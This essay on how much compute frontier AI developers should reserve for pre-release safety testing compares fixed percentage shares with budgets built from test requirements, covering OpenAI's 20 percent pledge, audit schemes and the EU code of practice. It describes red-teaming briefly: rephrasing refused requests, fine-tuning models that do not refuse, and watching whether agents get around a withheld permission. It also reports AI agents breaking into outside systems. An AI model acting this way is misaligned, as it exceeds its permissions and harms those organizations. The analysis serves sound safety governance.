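# How much compute frontier AI developers should reserve for safety testing before release

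## What safety testing uses compute for, and how developers divide their compute

Compute is the processing capacity that developers use to train and run AI models. They measure it in chip-hours (one chip working for one hour), in tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) or in dollars. Frontier developers are the handful of companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train the most capable general-purpose models. Before releasing a model, they test it for dangerous abilities, harmful tendencies and weak safeguards. These pre-deployment evaluations run on the same scarce chips as the company's research and paid services.

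Developers train a language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict very large amounts of text. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that researchers judge this raw model by how well it compresses the information in text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Kaplan writes that during this stage models learn to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful, honest and harmless assistants.

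Inference means running a model rather than changing it. Replying to customers uses inference, as does most safety testing. Reinforcement learning also uses a lot of inference, because the model has to generate the attempts it learns from. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a scheme for companies to report their compute use, which groups evaluations, reinforcement-learning attempts and the company's own coding agents under "internal inference". The computation most similar to safety testing is therefore often used to make the next model stronger.

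### What the tests consist of

Tests for dangerous abilities measure what a model can do when it tries. One ability that worries developers is AI research, since a model that does it well can speed up the building of its successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the example of CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results by rerunning its code and data, a prerequisite for original research. AI systems succeeded roughly 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later.

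Most of the compute in a test like this goes into rollouts. A rollout is one complete attempt by an AI agent at one task, and it can be long because the agent may write code, wait for it to run, read the error message and start again. METR, an outside organization that tests developers' models, found that an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, could complete tasks that would take a skilled person at least 16 hours. That was near the limit of what METR could measure without writing new tasks. Harder tasks generally require longer rollouts, so the tests use more compute as models improve.

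To find harmful tendencies, testers observe what a model does when nobody has asked it to misbehave. They might give an agent a routine job in a simulated office, withhold a permission that the job requires, and watch whether the agent reports the obstacle or finds a way around it. A single run reveals very little, because models choose their words partly at random and the same agent may behave well nine times and badly the tenth. Even a fault that appears once in a thousand runs matters in a product that runs millions of times a day. Testers therefore use compute to repeat each test many times. They also use it for grading, which they usually give to another model because there are thousands of transcripts to read.

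Safeguards are the measures that stop a model's abilities from causing harm, such as refusal training and misuse filters. Testers try to get around them. For example, a tester asks for instructions for making a toxin, gets a refusal, and tries again in another language, as dialogue for a novel, or in harmless-looking pieces spread over several conversations. When a second model writes these variations, each attempt uses compute to run that model, the model being tested, the filter and the grader.

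Some tests also need a version of the model that the developer will never release. A model with good refusal training declines most questions about pathogens, so a tester who only asks those questions learns very little about the model's underlying knowledge. Developers therefore use fine-tuning, a short extra round of training, to make a test version that does not refuse or one that has practiced the dangerous task. This is part of elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's best performance. Elicitation is the only part of testing that uses training compute as well as inference compute.

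The tokens a test uses are the number of tasks multiplied by the attempts per task and the tokens per attempt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test has 200 tasks and the model attempts each one ten times, using a million tokens per attempt, for a total of 2 billion tokens. Running the test on both the ordinary model and a version without refusals brings the total to 4 billion. A grader that reads every transcript processes another 4 billion, though reading tokens takes less compute than writing them. If the testers then let the model work twice as long on each task, to see whether more test-time compute (compute a model uses while working on a task) improves the result, the total compute roughly doubles.

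### Why compute is scarce inside a developer

Anthropic described how it manages its compute in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on October 26, 2026 to sell shares to the public for the first time. In passages quoted by the economist Li Gan in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool" that it uses for research, building models, paid services and its own internal needs. It plans and assesses the pool "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", and says that demand for compute has historically exceeded its capacity.

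In a fungible pool, no chip belongs to a particular job. An evaluation team that wants another hundred thousand chip-hours this week has to take them from a training experiment or from paying customers, and people will object in either case. Buying more compute at short notice is possible but expensive. Anthropic procures most of its compute under multi-year commitments made well before the chips are in use. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports from the amended filing that short-notice purchases helped turn a $974 million operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 into a loss in the third, on revenue of $17 billion.

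Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025 (the H100 is an Nvidia chip used as a common yardstick) and that Anthropic probably had over a million. The five developers with the most compute together probably had less than half of the AI compute running worldwide. But other companies hold the rest or have uses for it, and OpenAI and Anthropic have been bidding for more. The price of a chip-hour had already risen by about 30 percent in 2026 when Epoch AI published in May.

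Gan also infers from the filing that Anthropic seems to value an hour of research compute above the revenue the same hour would bring in. The company calls itself "first and foremost a research lab" and gives priority to frontier research, while customers want more than it can serve, so it appears to be turning away sales to keep chips in research. If Gan is right, the cloud provider's invoice understates what a safety test costs the company, which is the value of the research or sales the test displaces.

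A reserve is compute that the developer sets aside for evaluation in advance, outside the single pool, and that other teams cannot take when capacity is short. Without a reserve, testers have to compete for chips at each release, when the company most wants to ship. A developer can also delay or limit a release for safety. According to Gan, Anthropic reports in the filing that it has postponed releases and restricted early access to models to give safety measures time to catch up with the models' capabilities.

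### What developers disclose about the split

The best-known figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, posted on September 17, 2026. Anthropic proposed that developers measure how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they use their compute. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, the company estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its AI research and development compute between July 13 and July 20, 2026. AI-driven research and development used about 12 percent in the same period.

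Anthropic took one week of compute use and sorted it with what Gan describes as best-effort labels. These labels depend on who applies them, and a single week can easily mislead because testing comes in bursts. A week just before a model's release is very different from one in the middle of a training run. The figure is still useful as a first attempt, and Anthropic had no obligation to publish anything. The company also plans to embed outside evaluators who will monitor such numbers, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams.

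Anthropic cautioned that the share of compute spent on safety does not measure its total effort on safety, because safety research usually needs far less compute than training a frontier model, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post. This is a fair point about theoretical work, such as developing a theory of why models deceive, but it is less convincing for evaluation, which consists mostly of running the model.

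Gan reports, based on the registration statement, that paying customers accounted for at most 38 percent of Anthropic's total compute spending in 2025 and at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026. The rest, at least 62 and 73 percent respectively, went to research, model development, internal use and free users.

Other developers' public figures mostly concern their total compute. OpenAI has disclosed that its data centers' power capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Gan cites outside estimates of how OpenAI splits its compute spending between research and customers, which put research and development at about three quarters of the total in 2024 and about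 half in 2025. None of these figures shows how much compute goes to safety.

No frontier developer appears to publish a separate figure for evaluation compute, the compute it uses to run, repeat and grade safety tests. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (November 2026), Lifland was still urging companies to begin regular, audited reports of how they use compute. Even those reports might not show evaluation compute separately, because Lifland's example categories (AI research, safety research and serving customers) would include it in a larger total.

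### Six percent of what?

Anthropic's 6 percent is the share of its research compute that goes to all safety work. The share of its total compute that goes to safety testing is smaller, because testing is only part of safety work and research compute is only part of the total.

As a rough conversion, if everything outside paying customers counted as research, at 73 percent of the total, then safety's 6 percent of research compute would be 4.4 percent of all compute. If research was only half of the total, because free users and internal use took much of that 73 percent, safety's share would be 3 percent. If evaluations made up a quarter of safety work (a guess, since nobody outside knows), they would take around 1 percent of all compute.

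The same thing happens to any single round of tests. Suppose a round costs $20 million in compute, for a model whose training run cost $500 million. Both numbers are invented. The second has to be, because developers do not routinely publish the compute behind each model, though Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, urges them to. The other totals below start from Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense of $5.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026, which Gan takes from the filing, and count 73 percent of it as research.

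| Total | Size of the total | The $20 million round as a share | What a 5 percent rule would set aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| One training run (invented) | $500 million | 4% | $25 million |
| Research compute, one week | $312 million | 6.4% | $16 million |
| Research compute, one quarter | $4.06 billion | 0.5% | $203 million |
| All compute, one quarter | $5.56 billion | 0.36% | $278 million |
| All compute, one year at that rate | $22.2 billion | 0.09% | $1.1 billion |

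The testing is the same in every row, but its share ranges from over 6 percent to less than 0.1 percent. A company that wanted to look generous could report testing as a share of that week's compute, while a critic could report it as a share of the year's. The last column matters more for policy. It shows that "five percent for safety testing" might mean $25 million or over a billion, depending on the total, which people tend to leave out. A safety share, the percentage of compute that goes to all safety work, is likewise meaningful only if the total is stated.

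Safety testing's share of total compute can also change for reasons unrelated to safety. Outside estimates of OpenAI's compute imply that a constant 6 percent of research compute would have been 4.5 percent of all compute in 2024 and 3 percent in 2025, because research's share of the total fell. The share depends, too, on whether the total includes idle chips. Dean and Larsen count spares, downtime and racks not yet in use as a separate category, and leaving them out raises every other share. Shares measured in dollars can differ from shares measured in chip-hours, because an hour on a chip rented at short notice costs more than an hour on one reserved years ahead.

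The share of compute that goes to safety also depends on what counts as safety work. Dean and Larsen want to count any work that makes models more capable as capability research, even when it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, lean the same way because they would rather mislabel harmless work as capability research than miss real capability research. That makes sense for their purpose, which is to slow AI development, but it causes a problem when applied to testing. A hard test of research ability is useful both to the safety team and to the people training the next model, who need to know what the present one gets wrong. Under a strict rule, the compute for that test could count as capability research, and a developer that tested more would appear to be doing less for safety.

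No existing commitment sets how much compute developers must reserve for safety testing. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, six AI and chip companies promised to monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models, but Gan points out that the accord sets no amount of compute for safety research. It remains unsettled how much a frontier developer should reserve for testing a model before release, and how anyone could tell whether the amount was adequate. One answer is to fix a percentage of a named total in advance, so that outsiders can check it and developers cannot cut it during a busy quarter. Another is to start from the tests, decide how sure each result has to be, and reserve the compute needed. Skeptics of both approaches would keep testing modest and use the compute for other safeguards, such as monitoring, that can still prevent harm when a test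 has missed something.

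## The case for a fixed share of compute

When testers compete for chips just before a release, whoever decides knows what another week of testing would cost but can only guess what it might find. Testers will lose many of these arguments, even at a company whose leaders care about safety. If the company agreed a year earlier to reserve a fixed percentage of its compute for testing, the testers don't have to win the argument each time. Executives can still take the chips, but they have to break a rule, and if the rule is public, they have to explain why.

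A fixed percentage also grows with the company's compute, whereas an allotment of chip-hours that looked generous in 2023 would be tiny now. In Gan's example, a company's compute doubles every six months, so the compute in its 5 percent safety share doubles too. Testers need this growth because harder tasks mean longer rollouts, although nobody has shown that the compute needed for testing rises as fast as the number of chips.

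Competition is another reason for a fixed share. A developer that tests for an extra month worries that its rivals won't. If it can see them setting aside the same share of compute for testing, it has less reason to cut its own. Percentages are also easier to compare than chip-hours when one company has ten times as many chips as another. When Anthropic published its compute split, it said it would expect the numbers to shift if developers coordinated on slowing down. Dean and Larsen hope that audited figures could start a "race to the top".

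An outsider can also check a percentage without understanding the tests. With good logs and an agreed definition, they can confirm that 5 percent of compute went to testing. They would need a virologist, access to the model and some skill at elicitation to judge whether 200 virology tasks are good enough. The alternative, a budget built up from the tests, relies on an estimate of what the tests need, usually made by someone who works for the developer.

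The case for a fixed share depends on how the developer words the commitment and who enforces it. OpenAI's pledge, the best-known so far, was flawed in both its wording and its enforcement.

### OpenAI's 20 percent

In July 2023 OpenAI promised its new Superalignment team 20 percent of the compute the company had "secured to date", to be used over four years. The team's job was to ensure that AI systems far more capable than people would do what people intend. Less than a year later, Fortune (2024), citing half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, reported that it had never received anything close to that amount. The team got its chips through OpenAI's regular compute budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more, Quartz reported. They disbanded it in May 2024 after its two heads, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike,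 resigned. A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1 to 2 percent of compute, according to daily.dev's summary, *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

Part of the problem was that OpenAI's promise was ambiguous. One of Fortune's sources said nobody told the team whether it meant 20 percent a year for four years, 5 percent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 percent a year for three years with most of the compute in the fourth. Under the last reading, OpenAI could have technically kept its promise while giving the team very little compute until mid-2026.

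OpenAI's pledge also covered only the compute it had "secured to date" in July 2023, so the company could honor it in full while safety's share of its total compute shrank. OpenAI's data centers grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. If the 0.2 gigawatts approximate the compute it had secured when it made the pledge, 20 percent of that is 0.04 gigawatts, or about 2 percent of what it had at the end of 2025. If the pledge meant 5 percent a year, the share is about half a percent. Power is only a rough measure of compute. OpenAI may already have had contracts for chips that had not arrived, which would make the share larger, and newer chips do more work per watt, which would make it smaller.

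The episode counts only partly against fixed shares. The team was promised compute, but none was set aside, so it had to compete for chips every quarter, which a fixed share should prevent. The episode is strong evidence against promises that nobody audits, because outsiders had no way to notice the shortfall until people with inside knowledge talked to a reporter ten months later.

### The shares that others have proposed

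Gan notes that in 2024 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Because this is a share of spending, a company could count its researchers' pay toward it, along with work on ethical use that has no bearing on whether a model is dangerous.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress and proposes policy, wants the US government to slow frontier development. Its paper *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests setting minimum shares of a company's compute for two uses, for example 70 percent for serving customers and 25 percent for "transparent safety" work. The proposal is meant to leave little compute, at most 5 percent in this example, for everything else, including training the next model. The 25 percent is largely a way to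 keep compute out of capability research and is not based on an estimate of what safety work needs.

Dean and Larsen, who also belong to the group, would cap the share of compute used for capability research and let the company allocate the rest. In their example, a developer cuts that share from 64 to 19 percent. Most of the freed compute goes to customers, whose share rises from 19 to 51 percent. Research that doesn't advance capabilities and the classifiers that detect misuse each rise from 4 to 11 percent. But the cap wouldn't require this split, and the company could give all the freed compute to customers. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year.

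California may require a minimum amount of compute for safety by law. In December 2026 Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, which would limit the share of compute that the largest developers use for frontier research and development from April 2027. From July 2027 the state's Office of Emergency Services could also set that minimum for safety. The bill covers developers that spent more than $1 billion on such research in the past year, and it leaves the research limit blank for now, according to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) in *Analyzing SB 27*. They support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors.

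The most specific number comes from a pseudonymous post on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers. In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) argues that developers should commit to "25% compute for safety" by the time their models reach 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with the share rising after that. The index combines many benchmarks into one score, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 169. The proposed wording doesn't specify what total the 25% is a share of.

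The last column of the table converts each proposal to a share of all compute. Except in OpenAI's row, the conversions assume that 73 percent of compute goes to research, as it did at Anthropic in the first half of 2026, and that a given share of the research budget corresponds to the same share of research compute.

| Proposal | Share | Of what total | For what | Rough share of all compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
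| OpenAI, 2023 | 20%, over four years | Compute secured by July 2023 | Alignment research | 2% or less by the end of 2025 |
| Bengio and co-authors, 2024 | At least a third | AI research and development budgets | Safety and ethical use | 24% |
| Lifland and colleagues, August 2026 | At least 25%, as an example | All of a company's compute | Safety work that the company publishes | 25% |
| ptd, November 2026 | 25% once models reach 205 | Unnamed | Safety | 18% if research compute, 25% if all compute |

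Anthropic estimated that safety took 6 percent of its research compute, which works out to 3 to 4.4 percent of its total compute. Three of the four proposals therefore call for several times the share that Anthropic, the only developer with a published figure, appears to use.

### Where 25 percent and 205 come from

Only the LessWrong proposal includes a derivation of its figure, 25 percent, which is based on nuclear power. ptd writes that safety protocols and procedures often account for 20 to 30 percent of a plant's capital costs "at the lower bound", citing a technical record in a US government database and a vendor's answers to a European survey on small reactors. The proposal uses the midpoint of that range.

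The owner of a nuclear plant pays its capital cost once, to build it, while a developer's compute is a running expense, closer to the plant's fuel and staff. A larger problem with the comparison is that safety spending on a reactor goes mainly into systems that limit the damage when something fails, such as the containment building, backup cooling and emergency shutdown systems. Their nearest counterparts in AI are misuse filters and monitoring. If the comparison supports spending 25 percent on anything, it is on these safeguards, and it gives very little support for spending that share on testing a model before release.

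The percentage was also a result of the safety requirements for reactors. Regulators required that a plant survive particular accidents, such as a break in a main cooling pipe, and engineers worked out what that would take. No rule told builders to spend a quarter of their budget on safety. A plant that cools itself without pumps might be just as safe with a smaller share of its budget going to safety. Because the requirements are what made reactors safer, copying only the percentage into AI would not bring the same benefit.

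The 205 comes from a calculation about damage. The worst nuclear accident, Chernobyl, caused about $700 billion in damage. ptd takes the most damaging AI attack so far to be the theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026, at roughly $3 billion to $6 billion, when GPT-6 Astra was the strongest public model. The last ingredient is the assumption that danger doubles with every 5 points on the index. The score at which an AI attack could match Chernobyl is then:

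169 + 5 × log₂(700 ÷ D)

where D is the damage from the worst attack so far, in billions of dollars. With D at 6 the answer is 203, and with D at 3 it is 208, so 205 is near the middle.

The Binance theft is a poor basis for estimating how much damage AI adds, because the suspected group could already steal on a large scale when models were far weaker. *Binance's $6.4 billion hack*, a 2026 newsletter by crypto research regulation lab, reports that two blockchain-analysis firms attribute the theft to a North Korean group, and that the likely cause was a compromise of the systems Binance used to sign transactions. The FBI had blamed the same group for stealing $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in February 2025. If the worst attack that depended on AI did $100 million of damage, the formula would give 233 instead of 205.

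The doubling rule matters just as much. It is based on an older finding that 5 index points corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time. Nobody has shown that a model able to complete tasks twice as long is twice as dangerous, and ptd calls the assumption "heavily simplified and inaccurate". If danger doubled every 10 points instead of every 5, the threshold would be around 242.

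A rule meant to prevent a Chernobyl-scale disaster should start well before models can cause one. The proposal partly concedes this. The AI Futures Project puts AI that outperforms top experts at about 210, and ptd writes that asking for only 25 percent so close to that point "seems like a bad joke" compared with the stricter plans. The post's better argument is the political one, that companies might accept a modest demand with a concrete trigger, and that keeping to it would set a precedent for tougher ones. This may well be right, but it would equally support requiring 15 percent at 190.

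### How an auditor would check a share

Dean and Larsen describe in the most detail how to check what developers use their compute for. They want to limit capability research, but the same records would also work for checking the share reserved for safety testing.

The company first logs every job that runs on its chips. Each entry records the chip-hours, the chip type, the time and the person or account responsible. Entries for research jobs also list the code and datasets. Entries for inference list the model, the number of tokens and usually the transcript, except where the company has agreed not to keep a customer's data. Related entries are linked, so if a researcher starts an agent and the agent launches a training experiment, an auditor can trace the links from one to the next.

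The company then converts hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-hours, and estimates how much of its compute sat idle. AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the jobs into those that advance capabilities and those that don't. Every two weeks or so, the company publishes the split, along with its method, its conversion ratios, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It also publishes short descriptions of perhaps 30 non-capability projects, which it picks at random, weighted by the compute each one used.

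That sample would be fairly good at exposing large-scale mislabeling. If a tenth of the compute in the non-capability category belonged to capability research, 30 random draws would include at least one such project about 96 percent of the time. If only a fiftieth were mislabeled, the chance would fall to 45 percent. Readers would still have to recognize the project from the company's own description.

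In the last step, an outside auditor verifies the disclosure. According to Lifland, the auditor has to confirm both that the compute it can see went where the company says and that the company has no hidden compute. Hidden compute matters for a safety share because it shrinks the reported total. If a developer with 100 units of compute spends 5 on safety and hides 20 units of training at a partner's data center, its reported safety share rises from 5 to 6.25 percent with no extra safety work.

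Dean and Larsen do not think their basic method would withstand a company determined to cheat, but they argue that with additional measures, auditors could hold the error to about 6 percent even under heavy pressure. That is accurate enough for their own purpose, since the compute that feeds capabilities falls from 66 percent of the total to 20 percent in their example. It would also be accurate enough to check a 25 percent safety share, but it could be useless for a testing reserve. If the error is 6 percent of all compute, it is larger than the entire non-capability research budget in their example of an ordinary developer, and several times larger than the 1 percent or so that testing might use.

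Testing is easier to check, however. Much of the difficulty in Dean and Larsen's scheme comes from proving that compute labeled harmless did not secretly feed the next model. A developer with a testing reserve has to prove only that it ran the tests, which it wants to do, and it can give the auditor the transcripts and log entries. The auditor then confirms that the runs took place, used the model the company is about to release, and were not counted twice. These checks cover a small fraction of the company's jobs.

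Dean and Larsen would first put the disclosures in the safety frameworks that developers publish under SB 53, California's existing law on frontier AI, and later move them into financial reports, where false statements carry real liability. They think this would also push chief executives and boards to check the numbers internally before signing them. SB 27 would be slower, requiring independent verification only from October 2028, fifteen months after the state could first set a safety minimum. Until then, the regulator would have no power to audit. The bill also lets each developer choose how to count its computing operations. Lifland and colleagues point out that a company could choose a counting method, and assign its chips to different jobs, to make its research share look small. A developer could inflate its safety share in the same way.

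### Where evaluations fall in these categories

An auditor using Dean and Larsen's current categories could not report how much compute a developer uses for testing. Dean and Larsen divide internal inference, which includes evaluations, into a capability part and a safety part, depending on whether the work has significant side benefits for capabilities. The example of a public disclosure has no separate line for internal inference, so a reader can't tell whether an evaluation was counted as capability research or non-capability research.

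A single round of tests could also be logged under several headings. Running the model on a set of tasks is internal inference, but fine-tuning a version that doesn't refuse requests is training, so it would probably be logged as research. In Dean and Larsen's sample log, one research job of 12,400 chip-hours lists an evaluation script and a set of reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks on which a model trains. That job could easily involve both testing a model and improving it.

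Fixing this would take little work, because the log already records the model, the code and the person responsible. A company could add a field that marks pre-deployment evaluations and publish the total as a separate line. Jobs that mix testing and training would need a rule, and the safest is probably to count a run as testing only if its results are not used in training before the release decision. This would exclude some useful tests, because developers often find a fault and train it away, but the company would have little to gain from labelling training as evaluation.

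### Objections and replies

Most of the proposals above would reserve compute for safety research without guaranteeing any for testing. OpenAI's 20 percent was for alignment research. A company could meet a 25 percent safety share entirely by studying how models represent concepts and still rush the tests on its next release. The AI Futures Project's version fits testing especially badly. Lifland and colleagues would have auditors check that the company publishes all the code and outputs from its safety compute, with limited exceptions, so that the auditors don't have to distinguish safety work from capability work. But a test of whether a model can help make a pathogen produces outputs that nobody should publish. Even harmless test questions lose their value once they are public, because the next model can train on them. Much of pre-deployment testing would therefore need to come under the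 exceptions.

Defenders of a share can answer this by giving testing its own percentage, measured over a quarter or longer because testing comes in bursts. Suppose a developer reserves 1 percent of all its compute for testing over a 13-week quarter. If the testers use it all in the two weeks before a release, they can have 6.5 percent of the company's chips during that time. At Anthropic's spending in the second quarter of 2026, the reserve would be worth about $56 million. Other teams could use the chips at other times, as long as they had to return them when the testers needed them.

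Someone still has to choose the number, and critics can fairly say that 1 percent is as arbitrary as 25. One reply is that a rule can be useful without being optimal. In Gan's simulations, little is lost by committing to a constant safety share before knowing how well safety research works, unless the safety work also advances capabilities. This is less reassuring for testing than for research, because research usually produces something at any level of funding, while half of a test may leave the question open. If a conclusive test of some ability needs 3 percent of compute and the reserve is 1 percent, the company can comply fully and still not know whether its model is dangerous. If the test needs only 0.1 percent, the rest goes unused or is spent on unnecessary tests. Lifland and colleagues would let the government adjust their minimums as it measures what models can do. That would help,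 but someone would still have to work out how much compute the tests need, and a fixed number was attractive partly because it avoided that work.

Companies can also relabel capability work as safety work. A team that builds difficult coding tasks for training could call them a safety benchmark, and a required safety share would give its managers a reason to do so. Westover and Sheffield want a definition of capability work that holds up even when companies reframe what they do, and that reasonable experts would mostly apply the same way. They observe that the simplest such definition would count everything an AI company does as capability work, but they reject it because developers need room to use compute for safety. They are less concerned with how activities that use very little compute are classified. Testing may be one of those activities, so a definition that works for slowing AI down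 could be too loose to measure how much compute goes to testing. A testing reserve needs a narrower definition, which is feasible because it is much easier to list tests on a particular model than to define the boundary of all safety research.

The hardest objection to answer is that a fixed share rewards developers for using compute on tests, whether or not the tests are informative. A developer could fill its reserve by running last year's tests a hundred more times, and an auditor would approve the accurate logs even though nobody had learned anything about the new model. Lifland and colleagues accept a version of this criticism, describing compute shares as an imperfect proxy for lower risk. Ideally, they would have outside assessors estimate the risk directly and hold companies below a limit, such as a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month. But they think such a system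 would take longer to prepare and, because the estimates are subjective, would be easier for an incompetent or malicious government to abuse. Companies could start measuring and auditing a share much sooner. Meanwhile, outside evaluators could review a sample of the tests and judge whether they were worth running, which takes expertise but doesn't require estimating the probability of existential catastrophe.

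## The case for a budget set by what the tests require

A developer could set its testing budget the way nuclear engineers set their safety spending, by working out what the requirements would take. It would start with the decision it has to make, such as whether to release a new model with only the usual filters, and list the dangers that would make that decision a mistake. For each danger, it would choose a test able to detect it, decide how certain the result has to be, and estimate the compute needed. The sum of these estimates is the reserve. The developer can calculate what percentage of its compute this is, but it doesn't have to aim for a particular percentage.

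The percentage could vary a lot from one release to the next. Suppose, with invented costs, that proper testing takes $1 million for a minor update, $20 million for a new flagship model, and $120 million for the first model that could plausibly help an amateur make a pathogen. These costs equal 0.02, 0.36 and 2.2 percent of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense in the second quarter of 2026. A fixed reserve of 1 percent, about $56 million, would go almost unused in the first case and pay for less than half the testing in the third.

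A budget built this way is also easier to defend inside the company. An executive can cut a fixed share by a third without saying what testing will be lost, but if every chip-hour belongs to a named test, the executive has to say which question about the model will go unanswered. The developer still has to set the compute aside well before the release, because a list of tests doesn't stop other teams from taking the chips in a busy month.

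### The EU's version

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI contains the fullest written version of this approach. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and reduce "systemic risks", which are roughly society-wide harms. Independent experts wrote the code, published in July 2025, to explain how developers can comply.

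A developer that signs has to examine four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, loss of human control, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. It also has to look for others. It writes scenarios of how each could happen, tests the model, and compares the estimated risk with limits it set beforehand. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2025) points out that a company can't loosen these limits just before a release, because it has to set them first.

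Appendix 3.4 requires that testers have "adequate compute budgets", enough to run tests for long enough, in parallel and more than once. A run that stops too early can make a capable model look weak, and a single run can mislead through luck or a software bug. The appendix also requires enough staff and engineering support, partly so that someone checks the results for bugs or refusals that lowered the score. Testers also need enough time to design, debug, run and analyze the tests, and the appendix gives at least 20 business days as an example of what is appropriate for most risks and methods.

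The less time testers have, the more chips they need at once. In the earlier example, the model processes 4 billion tokens during a test. If the runs can take one of the four weeks, the testers need about 6,600 tokens per second. If the runs must finish in a day, they need about 46,000. The total compute is the same, but the testers need seven times as many chips running simultaneously, probably in the week when everyone else wants them too. A reserve that specifies only total chip-hours could therefore cover the total compute but provide too few chips to finish the tests on time.

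How much compute is "adequate" depends on the standard of evidence. The chapter requires tests with "high scientific and technical rigour". The glossary lists ways to show this rigour: large enough samples, measures of statistical power (the chance that a test detects a real effect) and repeated runs under different conditions.

Appendix 3.2 also requires testers to at least match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario being tested, and to give the model the kind of tools it will have in real products. Testers can adjust test-time compute, fine-tune the model and write better prompts. The compute needed for a misuse test therefore depends on the attacker, so a developer worried about a lone amateur can stop sooner than one worried about a state.

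The appendix gives no figures for these attackers. However, for security against theft and sabotage, the chapter's glossary describes one kind of adversary as a group comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals working for several months with up to €1 million. A developer could use that profile for its cyberattack tests. It would probably have to spend more than one such group would, because many groups will try after release and the developer needs to anticipate what the most successful one finds. But its testers can use a version of the model that doesn't refuse, which most attackers would have to create or steal.

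Appendix 3.5 extends all of this to external evaluators, who must have adequate access, information, time and other resources, on the same terms as the developer's own testers. The developer may not store or analyze the evaluators' test runs without permission.

The Code also allows less testing in some cases. During development, companies run lighter tests that don't have to meet the standards above. They can skip external evaluation of a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed, which requires, among other things, that it score no more than negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks. They also don't have to repeat earlier assessments that still apply. But they must estimate when a model will exceed the highest level of risk their models have reached so far. This estimate would help them set a reserve, since it gives them warning of the release that will need the $120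 million round.

### Who has signed, and what enforcement there is

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta is not on the list, and CSET reported in July 2025 that the company had said it would not sign.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies must comply with the AI Act either way. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025), companies that don't sign have to show by other means that they comply, for instance by analysing the gaps between their measures and the Code's. They may also face more requests for information and for access to their models. Signatories may withdraw at any time.

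Since August 2, 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026) calls technical discussions with companies its "first tool of choice". If those fail, the office can demand information, test a model itself, require measures to reduce risk, or ask a company to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. For Anthropic, 3 percent of a year's revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate would be about $2 billion, a hundred times the cost of the hypothetical $20 million round. Even a 1 percent chance of the maximum fine would justify paying for the tests if avoiding a fine were the only motive.

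The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Developers of the most capable models received extra questions. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. Citing Euronews, *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic received requests after their AI agents broke into outside organizations' systems. Both companies had already handed over documents, but the office judged them insufficient. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption puts testing outside the office's authority. If they are right, the office's powers would be weakest before release.

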